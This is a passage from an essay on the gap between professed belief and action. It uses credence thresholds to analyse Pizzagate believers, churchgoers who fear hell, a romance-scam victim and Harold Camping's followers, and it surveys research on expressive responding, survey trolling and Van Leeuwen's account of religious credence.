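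But there were less demanding things to do than carry out a raid. Suppose that the same person would give up 1,000 weekends to avoid the prison sentence or injury that a raid might bring. Freeing the children is then worth 20,000 weekends to him. If a weekend spent watching the door had even a one in a hundred chance of leading to a rescue, its threshold would be 0.005. Having to travel across the country might make the sacrifice ten times as large, which would still raise the threshold only to 0.05. These figures are invented, and a believer who thought that the police were part of the plot would consider a rescue less likely. Still, the neglected action with the lowest threshold sets the limit on credence, and that action is unlikely to be the raid.

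Levy answers the reply by pointing to the number of professed believers. If the polls were right, several hundred thousand of them lived within easy driving distance of Washington. Thousands would have owned guns, and quite a few would have been police officers. Some would surely have organised a rescue if they had truly thought that children were being abused at a known address. This argument is stronger than one about a single believer, who may be timid, busy or convinced that somebody else will go. In so large a group, some people should have had a low threshold for acting, and they could see that no one else was going. Levy concludes that many of the professed believers never sincerely believed the theory.

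A defender of moderate credence could say that believers did act. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *We Don't Have Enough Proof* describes people who thought Pizzagate was real but felt they lacked proof, and who wanted enough publicity to force a proper investigation. Posting online is sensible for someone with a credence of 0.2 who thinks publicity works, but we would also expect it from someone who finds the story entertaining.

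Welch himself fits moderate credence better than it first appears. *We Don't Have Enough Proof* attributes his trip to the same wish to be certain, and people who are already certain have no need to check. A credence of 0.5 can justify a trip to look in the basement, but it less easily explains why Welch took three guns.

### Hell and Pascal's wager

With hell, the loss may be infinite. Mercier tells 80,000 Hours that anyone who believes the theologically correct version is completely irrational to commit a sin that could send them there, because they are risking an eternity of torment for a small pleasure. If L is infinite and repentance is certain to work, C/(eL) is zero, and any credence above zero makes repentance worthwhile. A churchgoer with a credence of 0.3 in hell then has as much reason to reform as one with a credence of 0.9. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal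 reasoned the same way in his wager, arguing that people should stake the finite pleasures of this life on the chance of an infinite reward.

If hell is an infinite loss and reform leaves the churchgoer with even a slight risk of it, reforming and not reforming both have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value no longer favours either. He needs a further rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest chance of hell. Under that rule, the size of his credence still makes no difference, as long as it is above zero and he thinks reform reduces the risk. He might also worry about a different god who punishes churchgoers, but someone who professes a particular creed presumably thinks such a god less likely than his own.

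A very large finite loss gives almost the same result. If hell is a million times as bad as the tedium of a reformed life, and reform has an even chance of saving him, the threshold is 0.000002.

The churchgoer says that the *unrepentant* go to hell, so he may be planning to repent when he is old. In that case, reforming now helps him only if he would otherwise die before repenting. If he puts the chance of that at 1 in 100, the efficacy of reforming now is at most 0.01 and the threshold rises to 0.0001. He has a better excuse than before, but it comes from his views about forgiveness, and a credence of 0.3 is still 3,000 times the threshold.

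### Attempts to raise the threshold

Perhaps the churchgoer cares less about hell because it is a long way off. Economists model impatience with a discount rate. At 5% a year, a loss 40 years away counts for 1/1.05⁴⁰, or about one seventh, of the same loss today. That makes a threshold seven times higher, raising 0.01 to 0.07. An infinite loss divided by seven is still infinite. But if hell is a series of equally bad years, discounting each year separately makes the total finite. An eternity of hell starting today then counts as much as 21 undiscounted years, and one starting in 40 years counts as much as three.

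Suppose a man has moderate credence in hell but does not live piously. Suppose also that 40 years of piety would be certain to keep him out of hell, and that each year of hell is 1,000 times as bad as a year of piety is tedious. At a discount rate of 5%, the piety counts as 18 years of tedium and hell as about 3,000. Piety is then worthwhile for him if his credence in hell is above 0.006, a threshold far too low for moderate credence to explain his behaviour. The threshold rises to 0.27 at a discount rate of 15% and to 0.75 at 18%. At 20% it passes 1, which means that piety would not be worthwhile even if he were certain that hell exists.

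So at some discount rates, a churchgoer with moderate credence could go on sinning without being inconsistent. However, a man who discounts at 15% would give less than £4 today for a promise of £1,000 in 40 years. He should have no interest in saving for a pension, so we can check whether he has one. If he does discount that steeply, his impatience is most of the explanation, since it raises the threshold from 0.006 to 0.27. Impatience also couldn't excuse anyone in the Pizzagate case, where the abuse was supposedly happening at the time.

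Risk aversion usually makes the problem worse, because risk-averse people are more willing to take precautions. The householder's £1,500 barrier against a £10,000 flood has a threshold of 0.15 if she considers only her expected loss in pounds. If she has £20,000 in total and logarithmic utility, meaning that halving her wealth would hurt her equally however much she had, her threshold falls to about 0.11. Risk aversion can have the opposite effect when the precaution is itself a gamble. Someone who raids a restaurant may end up in prison without having freed anybody, and a risk-averse person will give that outcome extra weight. But then his fear of prison explains his inaction, and it could keep him at home even if he were certain about the children.

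Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, doesn't help either. According to the theory, people usually give small probabilities too much weight. The formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 to choices about losses gives a probability of 0.01 a weight of about 0.04. In the theory, people are also less sensitive to each further pound they lose, but this only partly offsets the overweighting. For a precaution that is certain to prevent a loss 100 times its cost, the threshold falls from 0.01 to about 0.003. If people overweight small probabilities, a person who does nothing must have an even lower credence than the simple formula implies.

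People sometimes do the opposite and ignore very small probabilities. Someone who treats anything below one in 10,000 as impossible can disregard even an infinite hell if her credence in it is lower than that. This is a reasonable account of the way many unbelievers live, but it can't explain the behaviour of somebody with a credence of 0.3, which is far above the cut-off. The cut-off might apply instead to pe, the probability that acting would make a difference. That would excuse the altruistic voter, whose vote has at most a one in ten million chance of stopping the policy, but it would excuse her however high her credence was.

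The remaining explanation is weakness of will, as with Fred and his umbrella. It fits the churchgoer well. Sins are tempting and hell is far away, so he may judge that he ought to reform and still not do it. If this explanation is right, we would expect him to regret his sins, make resolutions and perhaps avoid places that might tempt him. Weakness of will is less convincing for Pizzagate, because it is hard to see what tempted the reviewer to take children to that restaurant rather than another.

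Weakness of will also poses a problem for a defender of moderate credence, since it could stop even someone who was certain of hell from reforming. If we accept it as the explanation for a believer's failure to reform, that failure is no longer evidence that his confidence is low.

### When belief lapses as the stakes rise

Weatherson thinks that rising stakes can remove an outright belief without changing the credence behind it. On his test, a person who believes a claim should give the same answer, for the same reasons, to any question she is currently interested in, whether or not she is told to assume the claim. The shopkeeper with a credence of 0.3 in a flood says no when asked whether to clear the shop, but yes when told to assume that the river will flood. So while she is thinking about that decision, she doesn't believe there will be a flood.

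Weatherson restricts the test to questions that interest the person at the time, because otherwise hardly anybody would believe anything. Erwin, for example, can still believe that Agincourt was in 1415 when he isn't considering the bet he refused.

This might explain how Pizzagate believers could say one thing and do another without lying. A believer would take the theory as given in conversation, treat it as merely probable when he thinks about going to Washington with a gun, and go back to repeating it afterwards. Weatherson contrasts such temporary changes with the case of a stubborn man who would usually rely on the same beliefs whatever the stakes, until a $50,000 prize shocks him into reconsidering. The high stakes have simply caused this man to change his mind. Weatherson says he is much less confident of this distinction than of most of his book.

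Someone whose belief in a claim has lapsed has a good reason not to rely on it when being wrong would be disastrous, as in Erwin's bet. A believer in Pizzagate has a similar reason not to raid the restaurant, because if the theory is false he would terrorise innocent people and go to prison for nothing.

In the puzzling cases, however, the disaster happens if the claim is *true*. A man who goes from taking it as given that children are being abused to thinking it merely probable still has an excellent reason to watch the door or take his own children elsewhere. The same is true of the churchgoer if he stops taking hell's existence as given and gives it a credence of 0.3. Losing the outright belief therefore does not change the upper limit on credence.

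### Costly action on incredible claims

People also sometimes make large sacrifices to act on a claim that hardly anyone could find convincing, but this doesn't always show that they believe it. *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022) argues that widespread false beliefs rarely cause costly behaviour directly, and notes that different cultures justify similar practices with different beliefs. Mercier gives 80,000 Hours the example of bloodletting. About a third of the world's cultures have practised it, many without ever hearing of the Greek and Roman theory that European doctors used to justify it. If a doctor would have bled his patients anyway, we can't infer how strongly he believed the theory from how much blood he took.

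Some scams are harder to explain away, because victims have no reason to hand over money apart from the story. Levy discusses Eve, whose case comes from Becky Holmes's book on romance fraud. Eve was lonely and in poor health, and her marriage had broken down. On a dating app she met "Michael", who said he was a soldier and soon told her that the UN had posted him to South Sudan. He sent her a picture of a rusty box full of gold bars and asked for £5,000 to bring the gold to England for them both. She didn't send that, but she repeatedly sent smaller sums. When he asked for £2,000 to join her, she sent £1,200. He then claimed to be stuck at Tel Aviv airport without his passport or money. Finally, supposed kidnappers demanded about £10,000 for his life, and Eve went to the police, who showed her that the photographs weren't of him.

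A low credence in a large prize seems to explain this easily. If a life with Michael was worth £100,000 to Eve, it made sense to send £1,200 at any credence above 0.012, assuming the money would bring him to her. She could have thought he was very probably a fraud and still made a reasonable bet. Her refusal to pay for the gold also fits if she thought that Michael might be real but that the gold almost certainly wasn't. Perhaps, though, she just didn't have £5,000.

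Levy rejects this explanation. He argues that when the stakes are high and people are paying attention, they act on what they think most likely, and don't bet money on a claim while they have high confidence in a conflicting one. This can't be right as a general principle, because people insure their houses for decades while being confident that the houses won't burn down.

His comparison with gambling is more persuasive. Millions of people spend a few pounds on lottery tickets, but few would spend thousands at such poor odds. Victims of romance fraud do spend thousands, over weeks or months, with plenty of time to think. Levy contrasts them with Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist who put $50,000 in a shoebox and handed it to a stranger. She had told a caller that she didn't even believe he was a CIA agent. But the callers had kept her on the phone for nearly five hours, and fear and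 exhaustion had impaired her thinking.

Low credence is also hard to reconcile with repeated payments, because each broken promise should lower it further. Suppose Eve began with a credence of 0.5 that Michael was genuine, and each broken promise was four times as likely from a fraud as from an honest man. Her credence should have fallen to 0.2 after one broken promise, 0.06 after two, 0.015 after three and 0.004 after four. By then, sending another £1,200 would no longer have been worthwhile. Some victims may update more slowly because they are unusually trusting. Levy notes that an implausible story can even help a scammer by putting off everybody except the most credulous, but he doubts there are enough such people to support all the world's scammers.

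Levy proposes that victims like Eve are betting on a fantasy. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is betting on a future draw, but Eve was also betting on the present, since if Michael was genuine, a man who loved her was already on his way. Levy thinks that people find it more rewarding to imagine something that may be true now than something that might happen later. Sending money helped Eve keep the fantasy going, because it was a sign to herself that she believed it.

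If the pleasure of sustaining the fantasy was worth £900 to Eve, the £1,200 payment had a net cost of only £300, and her threshold drops from 0.012 to 0.003. She would then have had reason to pay even after the fourth broken promise. Her credence still matters because, as Levy says, victims who were wholly convinced of the fraud would walk away. But it can be tiny, and the immediate pleasure now explains most of why she paid. Levy suggests that some of the people who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 may have been making a similar bet on a world in which Donald Trump had won the election.

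Levy knows of no direct experimental evidence for his proposal. As possible indirect evidence, he mentions an American sweepstakes company that did well with letters telling people that they might already be winners. He also suggests an experiment in which some participants would bet on the turn of a card. A partner with a known probability of lying would tell the others that they had already won and that the money was in a hidden kitty. If the prize and the chance of winning were the same, anyone who weighed only credence and money should stake the same amount in either case. Levy predicts that people will stake more on the money that may already be theirs.

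## What surveys, payments and wagers show about how firmly people believe

The shopkeeper's credence of 0.3 and the 0.2 of the woman with the microchip theory are made up. To explain real people's inaction by their low confidence, we need evidence of that confidence other than the inaction. Surveys are the obvious first source, but a person who ticks "agree" next to a false claim might be convinced of it, half believe it, never have heard of it before, or be joking.

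### Asking the same people twice

If someone firmly believes something today, they will probably still believe it next month. In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) uses this to test how firmly Americans hold false beliefs. He asked people factual questions, asked how certain they were of their answers, and repeated the questions weeks or months later.

In one survey, he asked which of four things the US government spends least on: foreign aid, defence, Medicare (health insurance, mainly for older people) or Social Security (mainly pensions). Only 28% correctly chose foreign aid. People who were wrong were almost as certain as people who were right, averaging 2.83 against 2.92 on a five-point scale. When 1,749 people answered again one to three weeks later, 65% of those who had been right repeated their answer, compared with 49% of those who had been wrong. Someone clicking at random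 would repeat an answer a quarter of the time, so the wrong answers weren't pure guesses. But people who were very certain of a wrong answer were hardly more likely to repeat it than people who weren't certain at all.

In his other surveys, Graham asked questions with two possible answers and had people rate their certainty from 50% to 100%. He could then compare a person's credence in the same answer at different times. One Republican was 87% sure that Barack Obama had never released his birth certificate, reasoning that its release would have settled the argument about where he was born. A year later, the same person was 75% sure that Obama *had* released it, so their credence in the original answer had fallen from 87% to 25%.

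Two of these surveys covered science and Covid, and 2,999 people answered both times. On politically contested questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, people who had claimed to be 100% certain of a wrong answer were on average 77% sure of it when asked again, compared with 93% for people who had been 100% certain of a right answer. Answers about the climate were the least stable. People who denied that the planet had warmed were about 81% sure at first, but on average less than 50% sure the second time.

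Wrong answers were about as unstable on questions that no political party cared about as on political ones. People who were certain that electrons are larger than atoms became less certain when asked again, much like people who were certain that vaccines cause autism. The firmest false belief that Graham found was that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the CDC, the American public health agency. People who were 100% certain of this the first time gave it a probability of 86% the second time.

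Graham concludes that most confident wrong answers are "miseducated" guesses. The person remembers something that points towards that answer and feels sure for a moment, but might remember something else next time. This supports the low-confidence explanation, since people who claim to be certain of a falsehood would usually be less convinced than they say.

However, individual credences may have differed widely from the average of 0.77. The average would be the same if 54% of the people were still completely certain and the rest had no idea and answered 0.5. So some people may be firm believers even when the group as a whole looks doubtful. Random clicking could also make answers unstable, but Graham found the same gap between right and wrong answers among people who passed his attention checks.

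His results also cast doubt on whether credence stays steady. People who started in the middle of the certainty scale changed their answers more than people who started at the bottom, often going from modest confidence in one answer to modest confidence in the other. The thresholds for the shopkeeper's car, stock and cellar predict a consistent pattern only if her credence stays the same from one decision to the next. If she forms a new opinion about the flood each time, she might clear the shop on Friday and leave her car by the river on Saturday.

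Some people may have no opinion until a pollster asks for one. Levy gives the example of a survey question about whether Hillary Clinton gave uranium to Russia. Someone who has never heard the claim may answer by considering whether Clinton would do such a thing. They may even take being asked as a sign that the claim has some truth to it. Such a person isn't lying, but their belief can't have affected what they did before the survey, because they didn't have it then. This is another possible explanation of inaction, and it doesn't require a low credence or an insincere answer.

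Graham's figures are also too high to explain the most puzzling inaction. The average later credence in wrong answers to contested questions, whatever certainty people first claimed, was 0.64 in one survey and 0.56 in the other. A parent who gave Pizzagate a credence of 0.56 would not take their children to the restaurant named in the theory.

But the format inflates these numbers. A person who has no idea which of two answers is right will say 50%, which doesn't mean that they would pay half of a possible loss to guard against it. Graham also didn't ask about anything as outlandish as Pizzagate, so people's credences in such theories could be much lower.

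### Do more certain believers act more?

If low confidence explains why people don't act on conspiracy theories, those who are more certain should act more. Javier Granados Samayoa and Dolores Albarracín tested this in *Belief strength and the attitudinal and behavioural correlates of conspiracy beliefs* (2026), which combines three studies of 6,082 American adults. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *New Study Explains When Some Conspiracy Beliefs Can Lead to Action*, belief in a conspiracy theory was only modestly related to behaviour on its own. It predicted people's attitudes to the relevant actions better when they were certain of their view or thought it important, and better still when they considered the belief "actionable", meaning useful for deciding what to do.

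*The psychological factors associated with acting on a conspiracy theory* (Dolan, 2026) describes the three studies. In the first, which measured attitudes rather than behaviour, 1,959 people answered questions about the "great replacement", the theory that a powerful group is deliberately making white Americans a minority. Those who believed it looked more favourably on actions such as voting for politicians with strict immigration policies, especially if they were certain of the theory and thought it relevant to their decisions.

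In the second study, a nationally representative sample of 2,572 adults said whether they believed that Covid vaccines contain microchips or alter DNA, and whether they had had at least one dose. People who believed these theories had more negative attitudes to vaccination, and people with negative attitudes were less likely to be vaccinated. The link between belief and attitude was strongest among those who thought vaccination was an important issue. But the study measured importance instead of certainty, so it does not directly test whether doubt keeps people from acting.

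In the third and most useful study, Granados Samayoa and Albarracín asked 1,551 adults about a supposed "deep state" of officials working illegally against Donald Trump. Three months later, they asked the same people how often they had done things such as donate to campaigns or share political information. People who believed in the deep state tended to view these activities more favourably. This association was strongest among people who were certain of the belief, thought it important and considered it actionable. Favourable attitudes predicted what people reported doing over the three months.

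This finding modestly supports the low-confidence explanation. "Certainty" here means how sure people are of their own view, whatever it is, so someone who rejects the deep state theory can be as certain as someone who accepts it. The finding may partly reflect that believers and disbelievers who are certain differ more from each other than those who are unsure. We would expect this if credence guides behaviour, because credences of 0.95 and 0.05 favour different actions more often than credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

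The finding about actionability also fits the idea of an action threshold, since a belief helps people decide what to do only if some response within their means might work.

However, the data are correlational, as Granados Samayoa points out. People who donate to a campaign because of a belief may come to see that belief as certain and useful because they acted on it. The effect of certainty is also not limited to conspiracy theories. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* reviews studies of attitudes and intentions in general and finds that they predict behaviour better when people hold them with more certainty.

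### Answers that nobody believes

Some people who endorse a false claim don't believe it even slightly. Political scientists call it "expressive responding" when people answer to show support for their side instead of reporting what they think is true. It is hard to prove because researchers usually can't tell an insincere answer from a sincere mistake.

Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks found a way round this problem in 2017, during an argument about whether Trump's inauguration had drawn the biggest crowd ever. They showed people two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's inauguration and one of Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people in it. Obama's crowd was plainly larger. According to Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said*, one in seven Trump supporters still chose Trump's. About 4% of Democrats also picked the smaller crowd, a rough estimate of how many people answer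 carelessly. If Trump's supporters were equally careless, about one in ten of them gave a wrong answer because of their politics.

Low confidence does not easily explain the wrong answers. Respondents only had to say which photograph showed more people, and anyone could see the answer, even a Trump supporter who sincerely believed that the photographs were misleading and that more people had come to Trump's inauguration. Schaffner and Luks also found that people who were very interested in politics were especially likely to answer wrongly. This makes sense if they were being insincere, since someone who hadn't followed the argument wouldn't know which picture to favour.

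Schaffner and Luks hadn't registered their analysis plan in advance, so the result needed checking. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the experiment more than two years after the inauguration and got the same result, though the effect was smaller, perhaps because people cared less about the argument by then. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* notes that the replication mainly tested Republicans, so it doesn't show whether Democrats would do the same over a controversy of their own.

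PsyPost also mentions a study of voters in Florida, where many Trump supporters repeated his criticisms of postal voting but kept voting by post. They also misreported how they had voted in the past, which the researchers could check against official records. A better explanation for many of these voters is that they were repeating a party line, although a pollster might have thought they sincerely distrusted postal voting but were too unsure or too lazy to change their habits.

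Expressive responding may be more common on other questions than it was with the photographs, because exaggerating about the unemployment rate is less embarrassing than giving a visibly false answer. But the photograph experiment took place at the height of a row about the subject of the photographs, and most Trump supporters still gave the right answer.

Other people answer insincerely for fun, which researchers call survey trolling. The blogger Scott Alexander joked about a "lizardman constant", the roughly 4% of people who will tell a pollster that lizardmen rule the world. Levy thinks the figure varies with the question and with who is answering.

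Trolling matters most when a survey measures a very small group. In 2020, the CDC reported that about 4% of Americans were swallowing bleach to prevent or treat Covid. Levy describes how Leib Litman and colleagues repeated the survey with extra questions, such as whether the person had ever died of a heart attack. After they removed everyone who gave impossible answers, had swallowed a cleaning product by accident or had clicked "yes" by mistake, no reported cases of swallowing bleach were left.

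Robert Ross, Levy and colleagues used a similar trick to study conspiracy theories, making up a theory that the Canadian armed forces were secretly developing an army of super-intelligent giant raccoons to invade nearby countries. According to Levy, 104 people endorsed it and 940 rejected it. Of those who endorsed it, 68% also agreed that man-made global warming is a hoax, compared with 14% of those who rejected it. For stranger theories, such as the claim that 5G towers spread the coronavirus, hardly any believers remained once the researchers excluded people who had endorsed the raccoon theory.

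About 71 of the 104 people who endorsed the raccoon claim and 132 of the 940 who rejected it called global warming a hoax, which is 203 people out of 1,044, or roughly 19%. Leaving out everyone who endorsed the raccoon claim lowers this to 14%. Insincerity could therefore account for about a third of the people who called global warming a hoax, and for nearly all of those who blamed 5G for the virus.

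Levy treats endorsing the raccoon theory as a sign of insincerity, which it probably is for most people. But his point about uranium applies here too. A trusting person might assume that researchers wouldn't ask about the theory without some reason to suspect it was true, and someone who already thinks governments hide terrible things might give it a credence of 0.2. The raccoon question may therefore exclude some sincere but gullible people along with the trolls.

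Levy cites Jesse Lopez and Sunshine Hillygus's *Why So Serious?* (2018), which flagged 55% of professed Pizzagate believers as likely to be insincere. This strengthens his case that many of them never believed the theory, but it doesn't explain why so few acted. If 400,000 professed believers lived within driving distance of the restaurant, removing 55% would still leave 180,000, almost none of whom acted. Their inaction needs another explanation, such as low confidence or an opinion they first formed when a pollster asked.

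### Paying for correct answers

Paying people for correct answers can discourage insincere ones. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues paid some people for correct answers to political questions and paid others nothing. Even small payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

Bullock and colleagues took this as evidence that people had been cheering for their party. But payment can change someone's answer for other reasons. A woman who opposes the government might say that unemployment has gone up, but say that it has gone down when she is offered £1 for the correct answer. She may have known this all along. Or she may still think that unemployment has gone up, but expect the researchers to rely on government statistics, which she considers fake. Levy raises this possibility, in which the payment would have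 made her answer less sincere. Or the money may have made her think harder and remember how many shops in town were hiring, in which case both answers were sincere.

It would help a little if the question named the source of the correct answer. If the researchers ask about the official unemployment rate, the respondent no longer has to guess which figure they will use. But they would then learn what she thinks the government has published, not what she thinks has happened to unemployment.

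Bullock and colleagues also offered some people money for admitting that they didn't know. Graham explains that the payments were worth 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times the value of a random guess. If a question has four possible answers and the right one earns £1, a random guess is worth 25p on average, so a payment of 1.5 times that would be 37.5p. A person who cares only about the money should take it if her credence in her best answer is below 0.375. People who took these payments were therefore aware that they were unsure. But those who turned them down may have been nearly certain or only slightly above the cut-off.

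Graham measured credence more precisely with a series of choices between tickets for a prize draw worth up to $100. People first chose an answer and a ticket that would win if that answer was correct. They then said whether they would rather have that ticket or one with a 6 in 10 chance of winning the same prize, then a 7 in 10 chance, and so on up to 99 in 100. Someone who prefers the ticket for her answer to an 8 in 10 chance, but would take a 9 in 10 chance over it, has a credence between 0.8 and 0.9 in that answer.

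This method works however people feel about risk. Let U be how much better off a person would feel with the prize than without it. A ticket on her own answer is worth pU to her, where p is her credence, and a ticket with a known chance q is worth qU. She should prefer the ticket on her own answer when pU > qU, which is equivalent to p > q for any positive U. The householder's decision about the flood barrier, by contrast, depends on both her credence and her attitude to risk.

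Graham used the tickets in one of his science surveys, where 1,016 people answered both times. The table compares three averages: the credence people first gave their answer, the credence they gave it when asked again, and the credence implied by their choice of tickets in the second survey.

| Questions and first answer | First survey | Asked again | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested, right | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
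| Contested, wrong | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| General science, right | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| General science, wrong | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On contested questions, the tickets lowered the figures for wrong and right answers by about 0.05 each. If many people had given wrong answers out of party loyalty, the prospect of $100 should have made them less willing to stand by those answers, and the figure for wrong answers should have fallen much more than the figure for right ones. The similar drops suggest that most people who gave wrong answers believed them, though without much confidence.

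The same comparison counts against the idea that people were second-guessing the researcher. A woman who is 90% sure that vaccines cause autism may realise that Graham will count "no" as the correct answer. If she wants the money, she should bet on "no", and her tickets would then show a credence near zero instead of 0.9. If many people had done this, the tickets would have lowered the figures for wrong answers by far more than 0.05. A few people could still have bet this way without changing the average much, and many more might do so if the question were about microchips or stolen elections.

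Other research also suggests that expressive responding is real but limited. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* summarises a later paper in which Graham reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles. On average, payments and other methods of discouraging expressive responding reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about a quarter. Payment for correct answers reduced it by about a third, but it is also the method that gives people a reason to guess what the researcher thinks.

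Most of the gap therefore remains when people have a reason to be honest. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?* reports on a study that surveyed people eight times during and after the 2020 US presidential election, and concludes that they believed the falsehoods they endorsed. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes evidence that Democrats and Republicans may have sincerely disagreed about the economy after Trump's return to power. But evidence that people are sincere doesn't show that they believe firmly, because a person can sincerely say that the economy is getting worse with a credence of only 0.6.

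### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

Levy notes in *Conspiracy theories as serious play* that some people stick to their answers when offered money and also act on them, as some rioters at the US Capitol did. He thinks many of these people sincerely believe what they say. A field experiment on a doomsday prophecy gives a better idea of how confident such people can be.

Harold Camping, a Californian radio preacher, taught that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011 and destroy the world five months later. Shortly before the date, Augenblick, Cunha, Dal Bó and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 straight away and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later, after the date had passed (*The Economics of Faith*, 2016). Nearly all preferred the $5, even to $500. The researchers made the same offer to some Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect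 Christ to return but didn't share Camping's belief about the date. Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for much less than $500.

Suppose a follower cares only about the money, and p is her credence that she will have no use for it after 21 May. The promise of $500 is worth (1 − p) × $500 to her. She should prefer the $5 only if the promise is worth less than $5 to her, that is, if p is above 0.99.

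The followers' choice puts a lower limit on their credence, whereas the Pizzagate reviewer's behaviour put an upper limit on the reviewer's. Someone motivated only by money would have to be almost certain of the prophecy to turn down such a good offer.

The followers might have been impatient or doubted that the researchers would return with the money. Suppose a follower, for either reason, values a dollar promised in four weeks at only 25 cents today. The $500 is then worth (1 − p) × $125, and p must still be above 0.96 for her to choose the $5. To make the same choice at a credence of 0.5, she would have to value a promised dollar at 2 cents or less. The Adventists are a useful comparison because they probably trusted the researchers about as much as Camping's followers did, and they were prepared to wait.

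Loyalty is harder to rule out. A follower may feel that accepting money to be paid after the Rapture would betray her faith, or she may not want to look like a doubter in front of a researcher. If her credence is 0.9, the $500 is worth $50 to her, so choosing the $5 costs her $45 in expected value. She might well give up that much to avoid betting against the prophecy. At a credence of 0.5, the cost would be $245, and at 0.1 it would be $445, a lot to give up for a gesture. The choice is therefore good evidence that a follower's credence was high, but not that it was above 0.99 rather than about 0.9.

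A follower with a low credence might still turn down the $500 if she feared that God would count her acceptance as doubt and leave her behind. As in Pascal's wager, even a small credence could then justify refusing. We can't tell from the choice alone whether followers have this fear, so we would need to ask them.

Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that people can firmly believe a claim that nearly everyone else finds incredible, though it covers only a few dozen people. They were committed enough to follow a preacher who had named a date, and they made their choice just before it. An ordinary churchgoer who says that the unrepentant go to hell has never had to put a date on it, and might choose quite differently if a similar bet could be devised for him.

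### Agreement, certainty and willingness to bet

Researchers usually measure belief in conspiracy theories with an agreement scale, but people can tick "strongly agree" for many reasons. In *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?*, 76.9% of people who completely agreed or completely disagreed with a particular conspiracy theory thought the available evidence proved them right. Strong agreement or disagreement is therefore usually a sign of conviction, but nearly a quarter of these people didn't think the matter was proved. Agreement was more closely correlated with how true people thought a theory was (0.92) than with how plausible they thought it was (0.82). The correlation with plausibility is still high enough that some people might agree with a theory simply because it sounds like the kind of thing that happens. Others might agree because the claim is part of who they are, as with Johan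 and his father, or because they enjoy annoying pollsters.

A certainty scale measures how sure people feel while they are answering. That is closer to credence, but the feeling may not last, and some people don't know how to turn it into a number. To help them, Graham gave some people four short examples before the questions. One described a person who lives in a city, doesn't own a car and has no idea what petrol costs, but has to say whether the average price is above or below $2. After choosing an answer, people learned that this person should say 50%. The training took most people little more than a minute and raised the correlation between their first and second reports of false beliefs from 0.15 to 0.21. Some of the instability must therefore come from how people use the scale, but a correlation of 0.21 is still very low.

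A wager gives people a reason to think carefully and answer honestly. But it measures their credence that the bet will pay out, which also depends on whether they trust whoever decides the result. Wagers worked well for Camping's prophecy because everyone would know by 22 May whether the Rapture had happened. They are much less useful for conspiracy theories, which often imply that the people who could settle the question are lying.

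Suppose someone offers the woman with the microchip theory $100 if a laboratory reports finding a chip in a vial of the vaccine. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the vaccine contains chips, but only a 2% chance that a laboratory would admit to finding one, she should put the chance of the bet paying out at 1.8%. She should therefore prefer a ticket with a 10% chance of winning the same prize. A researcher who used the bet to measure her belief would conclude that she was almost sure there were no chips. Because she doubts that a laboratory would admit to finding a chip, she also wouldn't see much point in sending off a vial herself.

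## The rival view that the attitude is not belief

Even a well-designed wager could mislead us about the woman with the microchip theory if her attitude to it isn't belief at all. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone wouldn't bet a penny on reaching anyone with it. The child doesn't believe the banana is a telephone, and it would be odd to say the child believes it weakly. Van Leeuwen thinks that many religious people, and some political ones, have an attitude that they call belief but that in several ways works more like pretending.

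### Factual belief and religious credence

Van Leeuwen starts with beliefs too ordinary to mention, such as the belief that dogs have noses. He calls these factual beliefs and identifies three distinguishing features.

One feature of factual belief, on this view, is that it guides behaviour in every setting where its content matters. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults pretended to have a picnic with young children, using modelling dough as biscuits. When an adult really bit into the dough, the children were startled. They had imagined biscuits but believed all along that it was dough. The imagining guided them only within the game, while the belief guided them both inside and outside it.

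Factual beliefs also supply the background for other kinds of thinking, a mark he calls cognitive governance. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's *David* falling off a boat will go on to imagine it sinking, because they believe that it is marble and that marble sinks. But imagining the accident doesn't make them believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea.

The last mark is that contrary evidence tends to destroy a factual belief, whether or not the person wants to keep it. If you believe that your bicycle is in the garage and then see that it isn't, you lose that belief at once, and perhaps also your belief that your flatmate isn't riding it.

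Van Leeuwen argues that religious credence usually lacks all three marks. Astuti and Harris asked Vezo people in Madagascar whether a dead person could still see, think and so on. Those who had just heard a story about a ritual were more likely to say yes than those who had heard a plain description of a corpse. Van Leeuwen infers that the Vezo have a factual belief that the dead are lifeless and a religious credence, active only in ritual settings, that ancestors can see. He says we could explain the answers with belief alone only by supposing that people believe something bizarre, such as "if I am in a ritual, the ancestor can see".

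His example of missing cognitive governance is the Itza' Maya, who say that some people turn into animals but never worry that their pork might be a person. For resistance to evidence, he cites Sauvayre's research on people who leave cults. In 71% of cases, a conflict of values, such as deciding that the guru was immoral, triggered the final stage of doubt.

Religious credence also has distinctive features. People who act on it feel that they are doing right *because* they are acting on it. They also elaborate on it freely. In 1741, the preacher Jonathan Edwards told his congregation that God was angrier with many living sinners than with many of those already in hell, though nothing in the Bible implies this. Someone who believes there are almonds in the cupboard doesn't feel free to add that there are cashews too. Finally, religious credence depends on people with a special standing in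 the community, who can lose that standing through bad character. A church may sack its pastor for an affair, which is unlikely to cost a firm's computer consultant their job.

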